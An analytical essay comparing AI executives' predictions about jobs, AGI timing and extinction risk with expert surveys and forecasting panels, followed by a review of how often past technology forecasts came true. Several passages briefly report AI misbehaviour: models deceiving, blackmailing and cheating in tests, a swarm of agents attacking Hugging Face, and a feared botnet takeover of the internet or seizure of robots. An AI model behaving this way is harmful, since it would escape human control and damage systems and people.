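In *The Gentle Singularity* Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become very plentiful in the 2030s, and that the cost of AI will eventually fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses. The cost prediction can be checked against actual prices, but he gives no deadline for it. He expects that people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also says the good outcome depends on first getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term.

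In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether it became a tool for individuals or a replacement for much of society. He said Meta wanted to give everyone a superintelligence of their own. The claim about this decade is hard to test, and the rest of the letter is mostly a product plan.

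### Jobs

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses milder wording, with half of those jobs "disrupted" over the same number of years. Official statistics can settle the unemployment claim by May 2030. The claim about disruption is much harder to score, because a job can be disrupted without being lost, as when a junior lawyer who used to draft contracts now corrects an AI's drafts.

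By June 2026 Amodei was more worried about how long job losses would last. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and workers moved on to others. Amodei argues that AI replaces thinking in general, and faster than people can retrain, so there is a "decent possibility" that many jobs never come back. He says he gives these warnings so that governments can prevent the damage. If wage insurance and tax incentives for keeping staff work as he hopes, his prediction will look wrong partly because governments acted on it.

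He has also made one prediction about work that has both a date and a probability. At a developer conference in May 2025, he gave a 70–80% chance that a company with a single human employee would be worth a billion dollars in 2026. In June 2026 he could point to businesses with a few people and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which is impressive but falls short of his prediction.

Huang rejects fears of widespread job losses. He told journalists in Berlin that AI was already creating work for the electricians, builders and network engineers who construct data centres, according to *ג'נסן הואנג עוקץ את אינטל*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. When one journalist asked what would happen to white-collar workers whose jobs disappear, he replied that it is the nature of the world for new businesses to appear and old ones to vanish, and that he thinks this is good.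 He also suggested that AI would let a plumber offer design services and a furniture salesman become an interior designer.

He gave no numbers or dates, so his prediction can't be scored. He and Amodei could both be right. If AI removed two million junior office jobs and created two million jobs for electricians and builders, total employment wouldn't change, but a 23-year-old with a law degree might be out of work for a long time. Construction jobs also tend to end when the building is finished.

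Musk made the most extreme prediction, saying in November 2025 that work would become optional within ten to twenty years. A fall in the share of people who work for pay could be a sign of this, but it would be hard to tell those who had stopped by choice from those who couldn't find a job.

### Warnings from executives and their staff

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Klainerman recalls. In March 2024 Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10–20%. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but he didn't say whether that meant extinction or something milder, so the two figures aren't comparable.

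Amodei gives disaster a 25% chance, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that "our odds are good" if people act carefully. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, because in his experience neat theories about how AI systems will behave are often wrong. But he has seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests, and he thinks a capable enough system with some strange, persistent and destructive habit could threaten humanity, however it got the habit.

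Employees began to speak more bluntly in 2026. In July more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international agreements. According to IFP, an American think tank, they claimed that their companies were close to fully automating that research and that this would pose serious risks.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. The summary at the top of that article changes "the next decade" to "this decade", which makes him sound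 far more worried. A 10% risk over the four years to 2030 is equivalent to 23% over ten years if the yearly risk stays the same.

Two days after Coxon's post, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. His prediction can't be scored because "meaningful" and "very near" are too vague.

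Amodei published his call to slow down the same month. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal on evaluators.

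Altman agreed about the pace and said it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let evaluators in. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly does not count as support for the whole plan. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support.

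Huang did not join them, and in a CBS interview that September he called the idea that humanity would be gone in a decade "completely false" and described warnings about AI as "irresponsible" and "not grounded in fact". He sees the recent incidents as a sign that AI companies are moving from experiments to products and must take safety as seriously as airlines do. According to Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, Huang considers existing laws sufficient until somebody finds a gap in them.

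Hubinger and Amodei hadn't said that humanity would be gone in a decade, only that there was a chance of it. If people are still here in 2036, that will barely help anyone decide between Huang and Hubinger. Suppose someone now thinks it equally likely that Huang is right and the risk is zero, or that Hubinger is right and it is 10%. After ten years of survival, her probability that Huang was right should be

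$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

or 53%, up from 50%. And if Hubinger's fear comes true, nobody will be around to score it.

Other optimists told the L.A. Times that doomsday predictions about nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K bug failed because people saw the problems and fixed them. They also think that even a very strong AI would need humans to build things for it in the physical world, which would make a dangerous attempt easy to stop. Amodei had already answered this point in January, arguing that an AI could take over existing robots and vehicles, and that people often do work for someone they have never met.

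Each of these executives also has money at stake. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering before Amodei's essay appeared, and some readers took the essay as marketing for the offering. Others suspect that the largest AI companies want regulations that new competitors can't afford to meet. Huang's confidence also serves his business, since companies that develop models more slowly would probably buy fewer chips. He said in Berlin that safety requires technology and engineering while presenting Nvidia's security system for AI agents. Coxon's warning is harder to attribute to financial interest because he gave up his job to make it, though that shows only that he was sincere.

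Amodei's most checkable warning is that within 6–12 months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators could test whether agents have that ability on a simulated network by September 2027. But if companies slow down as Amodei advises and the agents turn out to lack that ability, the test won't show whether the slowdown worked or, as Huang could argue, there was never anything to worry about.

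## Where industry and researchers disagree once the questions match

AI researchers collectively give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that AGI has already arrived. He and the researchers may not disagree, because Huang didn't say what he meant by AGI.

To compare two forecasts, we need to know whether they concern the same event, by the same date and under the same assumptions. Some mismatches don't prevent a comparison. If one person gives an event a 50% chance by 2030 and another gives it 20% by 2039, they disagree, because the second person can't consistently give it more than 20% by 2030.

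### The matched pairs

The table below pairs claims from people in the industry with the nearest survey or panel result. Several of the claims come from a list that Murphy and colleagues compiled to compare with the LEAP panel's forecasts. The economists' unemployment figure comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

| Industry claim | Nearest survey or panel result | Definition | Date | Conditions | Verdict |
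|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: 50% chance by 2030 of an AI with all human cognitive abilities | LEAP experts: about 20% chance of AGI by 2039 | Close | LEAP's is later | Match | Real gap |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | ESPAI 2023: 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 | HLMI is harder | Match | ESPAI assumes no major disruption to science | Gap of unclear size |
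| Huang: AGI has arrived | ESPAI 2024: even chance of HLMI by 2042 | Unknown | Differ | Unknown | Struck out |
| Amodei: AI could push unemployment to 10–20% by 2030 | Economists: 6% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid | Match | Match | Close | Real gap |
| Musk, agreeing with a post: AI and robots replace all jobs by 2030 | LEAP experts: 2% more US white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than in January 2025 | LEAP's is narrower | Match | Match | Real gap |
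| Amodei: 20% annual growth in the developing world | LEAP experts: nearly 6% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Close | He gives none | His is a goal | Struck out |
| Altman: ten-person, billion-dollar companies "pretty soon" | LEAP experts: even chance by the end of 2032 of three companies with at most five staff, each worth $10 billion | Differ | He gives none | Match | Struck out |
| Amodei: AI could cure most major diseases by 2036 | LEAP experts: tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria kill 500,000 people a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Differ | Differ | Close | Struck out |
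| The same claim | LEAP experts: AI-discovered drugs earn 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 | Indirect | LEAP's is later | He says only "could" | Weak sign of a gap |
| Musk: 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity | ESPAI 2024: median 10% and mean 18.3% for extinction or disempowerment | ESPAI's is broader | Neither has one | Match | No clear gap |
| Hubinger: over 10% chance of extinction within ten years | LEAP experts: 2% chance by 2050 that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | LEAP's is broader | LEAP's is later | Match | Real gap |
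| Amodei: 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | ESPAI 2024: median 10% for extinction or disempowerment | Unknown | Neither has one | Unclear | Struck out |

The 20% in the top row comes from multiplying two LEAP answers, an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be on sale at a reasonable price, which Hassabis doesn't require. But a company that had such a system in 2030 would have nine years to start selling it, so the difference in definitions can't explain much of the gap.

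The forecast for AI-discovered drugs is a better test of Amodei's prediction than the forecast of deaths from three diseases. Doctors can already cure two of those diseases, tuberculosis and malaria, but people still die of them because many patients don't get treatment in time. If AI had cured most major diseases by 2036, AI-discovered drugs would presumably earn much more than 25% of new-drug sales in 2040. Opinions on that share vary widely, though. A quarter of the experts expected at least 50%, and the median superforecaster expected 45%.

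Musk's probability of catastrophe is about the same as the researchers'. The large gap is between Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, and the LEAP panel. His probability is at least five times the panel's, even though the event he describes is worse and has to happen sooner.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts headlines about AI "doomers" with the 3% of researchers who named existential risk as their main concern. That figure can't go in the table because it is a share of people, not a probability.

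### Growth and jobs if AI progress is rapid

Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his co-authors ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 people who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Experts earned $100 an hour. Participants spent eight hours on the survey on average, compared with about 15 minutes for ESPAI. But only 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it.

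Participants forecast the US economy under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
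- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, whether or not businesses use it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%. Karger and colleagues mostly group the company employees and policy specialists together as "AI experts". The middle half of this group gave rapid progress a 5% to 20% chance, almost the same range as the economists.

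The table shows each group's median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% in early 2026. Growth was about 2.4% a year over the previous five years.

| Group | Growth around 2030 | Same, rapid AI | Growth around 2050 | Same, rapid AI | Participation in 2050 | Same, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
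| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even if machines outperform people at most things, the economists expect slower growth than the United States had between 1951 and 1973, when it averaged about 4%. Their most common explanation is that new technologies take time to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mention an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. No group's median forecast comes close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

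If AI progresses rapidly, the AI experts expect more growth than the economists do, but they expect less of it to reach ordinary households. They expect workers to receive 40% of national income by 2050, down from about 55% today, while the economists expect 45%. The AI experts put median household income at $95,000 after inflation, compared with the economists' $100,000.

The medians also leave out a good deal of worry. Karger and his co-authors pooled the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress and found roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

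Amodei's unemployment warning looks far from the economists' 6%, but unemployment only counts people who are looking for work. Someone who loses a job to AI and gives up looking isn't unemployed in the official figures. The share of adults with jobs avoids this problem. If unemployment reached 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, and participation stayed at 62%, that share would be

$$0.62 \times (1 - 0.10) \approx 55.8\%$$

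With rapid AI progress, the economists expect participation of about 59.3% at the start of 2030 and unemployment of 6%, which gives

$$0.593 \times (1 - 0.06) \approx 55.7\%$$

The two figures are almost identical. Ageing accounts for part of the economists' figure, since their slow-progress forecasts give 58.4%. Their forecasts are also separate medians, so multiplying them gives only an approximate result. But if progress is rapid, the economists expect about as many people to be out of work as Amodei does at the bottom of his range. If unemployment reached 20%, the top of his range, fewer than half of adults would have jobs, which is far below the economists' central forecasts.

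The economists offer little support for Huang's prediction of plentiful work for electricians and builders. If AI progress is rapid, they expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, and care and service work to grow from 46% to 57%. But Huang was talking about the people who build data centres, and they could do well for years while factory jobs disappear.

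Participants also judged six policies. Economists most favoured retraining for displaced workers, which 72% supported. Only 14% of them supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Among economists, 62% supported a package of longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which Amodei also favours, even though the median economist expected it to have no effect on growth or participation. Supporters may simply have wanted to protect people who lose their jobs.

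### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The analyst Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and his co-authors tested this by splitting up the variation in the economists' forecasts. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, both with and without the assumption of rapid progress. For growth around 2030, about 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%.

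They conclude that economists disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy much more than about whether it will arrive. That is right for these economists, but it partly follows from how small an effect they expect. A quarter of them gave rapid progress at most 6.7%, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, so this difference of opinion about AI changes expected growth by only

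$$(0.200 - 0.067) \times (3.3 - 2.3) \approx 0.13 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If they thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same difference would amount to 3.7 points. Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

The economists may also have stayed close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. If participants imagined different versions of "rapid", some of their apparent disagreements about economics would really be about AI, but their written reasons suggest that this was uncommon.

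### Explanations for the remaining gap

Different definitions explain some of the apparent gap between industry and researchers. Matching the questions removes the gap for Huang's AGI claim and several others in the table, but Hassabis and the LEAP experts describe nearly the same machine and still disagree about when it will arrive.

If financial interest leads people in the industry to predict fast progress and safe products, their forecasts should become more modest when they speak anonymously or leave their companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, come closest to testing this. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers anonymously. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies and nonprofits.

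The company researchers mostly saw a clear path from existing systems to AI that can automate AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. The interviews were anonymous, so a wish to attract investment can't easily explain the company researchers' confidence, though they could still have come to believe what suits their employers. The four who had left their companies held mixed views, which fits the idea that financial interest shapes belief, but they may have been sceptics before they left, and four people are too few to settle the question.

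If inside knowledge explains the gap, we would expect outsiders to keep underestimating progress and then move toward the insiders' view. One interviewee said people inside the companies had watched earlier arguments against rapid progress fail. Some outsiders have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a LEAP round from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed.

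The advantage may grow, because 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable research systems to themselves. But LEAP's experts already know what the insiders claim, and some have reasons to discount it. One called Amodei's forecast that AI would be doing 90% of coding within six months "a fantastic dud".

LEAP's comparison of its expert groups seems to count against both inside knowledge and financial interest as explanations for the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every suitable forecast. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 20. Industry employees as a group did not expect noticeably faster progress than the others.

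That result provides little information about the companies making the boldest claims. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but 8% of those who answered. As Portfolio notes, AI Impacts thinks ESPAI also under-represents researchers at these companies, so even a clear split between its industry and academic respondents would be weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

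Self-selection is the hardest explanation to separate from inside knowledge. Under this explanation, people at AI companies already expected rapid progress before they joined. Some of the company researchers told Field and colleagues that strong believers often leave academia for the leading companies. Universities may favour people who expect slower progress. One interviewee said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

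*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are also the least worried about catastrophe, but the reason is similarly unclear. Learning about the subject may worry people, or worried people may choose to learn about it. If LEAP follows members who change employers, it could eventually help to show whether jobs change people's views or people choose jobs that fit the views they already hold.

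People may also say different things in public and in confidence. If executives exaggerate in public, their private forecasts should be milder. But Jacob Coxon reports that executives express fear in private, which suggests they are more worried about risk than their public statements indicate. His account is the main evidence, because no survey has published executives' confidential forecasts. The interviews suggest that academics hold back too. One company researcher said that people in universities feel they can't discuss these scenarios without losing funding.

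The evidence on speed fits a mixture of inside experience and self-selection better than deliberate exaggeration, but it isn't strong. Field and his co-authors invited 182 people to get their 25 interviews, and found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the answers into the categories they compared.

### Whether warnings of doom are marketing

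Some critics think companies warn about extinction to make their products sound impressive. A system that might overpower humanity must be very capable, and capable systems attract investors. If they are right, the warnings should come mainly from people who profit from them, and be stronger in public than in private.

Many of the people who worry about AI have no commercial motive for saying so. About half of ESPAI's respondents in 2024, whose answers were confidential, put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. In 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the median respondent already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%.

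Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in the post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. His denial proves little, since someone running a stunt would say the same. His accusations are better evidence that it wasn't one. According to the L.A. Times, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing recklessly and playing down how powerful their systems could become. A company trying to impress investors would hardly want a departing employee to call it reckless, and it would have no reason to play down the power of its systems.

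The theory also fits Huang poorly. He sells more AI hardware than anyone, so he would have reason to repeat the warnings if fear of extinction were good for sales, but he calls them irresponsible.

Marketing could still affect which warnings a company publicises. Amodei's essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a call for caution can make a company look more trustworthy than its rivals. That would be a reason to discount the essay's timing and emphasis, but it wouldn't explain why so many researchers elsewhere had already reached similar conclusions.

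### Speed and outcome

With forecasts that assume rapid progress, we can separate disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about what will result. We can assume the industry's timetable is right and see how much of each gap remains.

The dispute over when AGI will arrive is by definition about how fast AI will progress. Most of the dispute over jobs by 2030 is too, at least for the lower end of Amodei's range, because the economists' forecasts come close to it once they assume rapid progress. The dispute over growth is instead about the speed of adoption, because the economists doubt that businesses could adopt even very capable AI quickly enough to transform the economy. The same question applies to Amodei's predictions about medicine.

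Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement about catastrophe. If LEAP's experts assume rapid progress, their median probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 rises from 2% to 5%. Hubinger puts the chance of something worse within ten years above 10%. The rest of the disagreement is about whether people could keep very capable systems under control and survive if they failed.

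People in the industry are on both sides of that disagreement. Huang and Amodei both sell AI and expect it to advance quickly, but they disagree about the danger. In the interviews, 20 of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Company researchers tended to see the clearest path to such automation, and the least concerned researchers were mostly academics.

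## How often optimistic technology forecasts come true

Dario Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases by 2036, and nobody can check that until then. Researchers have checked more than a thousand older forecasts whose dates have passed, and the share that came true is a starting point for judging new ones. That share ranges from 14% to 76% across studies, and much of the variation comes from how the researchers counted.

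### Building a base rate

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was writing a school textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The similar teams were a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and the 40% was the base rate of failure.

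Doing the same for technology forecasts requires deciding which past forecasts are comparable and what counts as a hit. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study of old forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The population that year was about 6.15 billion, and it reached 6.35 billion around 2003. The forecast was a miss by a strict standard, but a hit if a 5% error is allowed. It is also a hit under the rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which lets the date be wrong by up to 30% of the forecast's length. The forecast looked 20 years ahead, so any year from 1994 to 2006 would count.

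Vague forecasts are harder to judge. In 1964 a panel of experts predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. The forecast was wrong if it meant one vaccine against everything, but already true in 1964 if it meant vaccines against several common diseases. The same panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so the people checking that forecast assumed they were misreading it.

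People remember striking failures and successes and forget most other forecasts, so anyone can make forecasters look foolish or wise by choosing which famous examples to use. Mullins and her colleagues at the analytics firm Bryce avoided this problem by taking as many forecasts as they could from each of 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. They found 761 that were specific enough to check, but could determine the outcomes of only 435, of which 152 (35%) came true. The success rate would be 20% if all the forecasts with unknown outcomes had failed and 63% if they had all come true.

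### Hit rates from 14% to 76%

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel graded the list. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), written for the US Defense Department, checked forecasts from many sources. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers military technology and also cites a 2011 study of forecasts about mental health care.

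| Study | Forecasts checked | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Judges rated it good and on time | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Part of a set of about 300 | Up to 10 | Date within 30% | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | The rest of that set | 11 or more | Date within 30% | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology | 10 or more | Date within 30% | 37% |
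| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | About 20–30 | A working system exists | 76% (average score) |
| Mental health study | 18 scenarios | 30 | It happened, or didn't, as forecast | 72% |

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts were right about business computers and satellite television, and wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of their forecasts for computers and communication came true. According to the summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, the rate was 50% or less in every other field, including health. Albright argues that computing power was already rising steadily and its cost falling, so forecasters could extend a visible trend.

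They were also far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, some at odds as good as five to one, or 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they must have thought the items on the main list likelier than that. Someone who gives a hundred events a 92% chance each and sees 45 of them happen gets a Brier score of

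$$0.45 \times 0.08^2 + 0.55 \times 0.92^2 \approx 0.47$$

which is much worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50% every time.

Kott and Perconti's much higher figure is partly due to an easier test. They counted a technology as available if any country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. It did not have to be widely used. They gave partial credit, left out statements too vague to assess, and turned hedged forecasts into plain ones. Their ten assessors were senior US Army scientists, and Kott and Perconti held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range planning works. But they scored forecasts for 2020 two years early, which could only have lowered the result for technologies that were nearly ready.

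Like Albright, they found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command scored 87%, compared with 65% for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) still describe the overall accuracy as "76% or better".

### Trends and expert opinion

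In Mullins' sample, forecasts that extended a numerical trend had a success rate of 48%, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion. The 16% is weak evidence against surveys of AI researchers because it mostly reflects one group of experts. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one RAND report, the 1964 study that predicted "general immunization". RAND developed the Delphi method of questioning experts in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), and the 1964 study was an early attempt to use it.

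Mullins says that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. Her figures don't support this for expert opinion, which succeeded 17% of the time after she removed some extreme cases. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and failing to show that experts were worse doesn't show that they were better.

The 21% is also artificial because it assumes that every forecast event happens at some point within a 59-year period. Under the 30% rule, a forecast of average length, 18.5 years, gets a window of about 11 years, which is roughly a fifth of 59. But human hibernation may never happen, so a guess about when it will arrive has a lower chance of being right. Muehlhauser doesn't find the comparison convincing either.

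Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. This distinction is useful for AI because many researchers agree that machines will eventually match people but disagree by decades about the date.

The studies disagree about whether distant forecasts do worse. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop after ten years, but Mullins found hit rates of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. The 30% rule may make distant forecasts look more accurate than they are, because it allows a ten-year forecast to be three years out and a thirty-year forecast to be nine years out. Open Philanthropy also chose Mullins' reports partly for their rigour. Her larger 2012 review for the Defense Department, which covered 1,055 forecasts, found that short-range ones did better, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech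 Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

Muehlhauser complains more broadly that we learn little from hit rates unless we know how hard the forecasts were and how confident the forecasters felt, and most of the old forecasts came without probabilities. Forecasters can also score well by making easy forecasts. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and explains that he mostly made very conservative predictions or bet against other people's bad ones.

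The studies also can't show why some forecasts did better, because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. A forecaster with a good trend line to extend may have an easier subject. Mullins tested combinations of up to four characteristics, such as method, subject and length, and none predicted which forecasts would succeed.

### Dates for human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. His prediction is close to the definition of HLMI, but doesn't require machines to be cheaper. His deadline passed in 1985, and ESPAI's 2024 respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042, 57 years later.

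Simon had done better on a narrower question. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This happened, but 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A timeframe of about 20 years is convenient for forecasters because it is short enough to interest funders and readers, but long enough that the forecaster may have retired before the prediction can be checked.

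Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that this result rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The two had taken the column to record whether a person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. Both agreed that this was a mistake. The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, so the error doesn't affect it, but we can't tell from their paper whether experts know more than other people about when AI will arrive.

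### Radiologists and driverless cars

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and the ten-year one falls in late 2026. In 2025, American hospitals offered more than 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record. That year, Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

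He has a good case for some kinds of image. A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which published its final results in January 2026, compared radiologists assisted by AI with the usual two radiologists reading each scan. The AI-assisted group did at least as well at finding cancers, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, though they still read the scans.

Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hospitals need someone to take responsibility when a diagnosis is wrong. If AI makes scans quicker to read, doctors may order more of them, which would keep radiologists busy.

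Driverless cars have followed a similar course. In 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of this happened. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it provided around 400,000 paid rides a week in several American metropolitan areas.

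That is a real business, but Waymo provides far fewer than one in a thousand of the hundreds of millions of trips Americans make each day. A forecast in 2015 that members of the public would be able to hail a driverless car by 2020 would have been right, but a forecast that most people would do so by 2025 would have been badly wrong. Driverless taxis would count as a success under Kott and Perconti's rule, which requires only a working system.

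People often move from claims about what an AI system can do to claims about how widely it will be used, without noticing the shift. Hinton, for example, went from image analysis to the future of a profession in a couple of sentences.

### Whether sellers are more optimistic

The retrospective studies hardly test whether people exaggerate the prospects of what they sell, though it seems obvious that they do. Fye and colleagues looked at nine characteristics of forecasts, including the type of publication, and found that only the method and the length of the forecast made a significant difference. Forecasts in government reports succeeded about as often as those from other sources. But Fye and colleagues didn't compare companies' forecasts of their own products with outsiders' forecasts of the same products, which is the comparison we would need.

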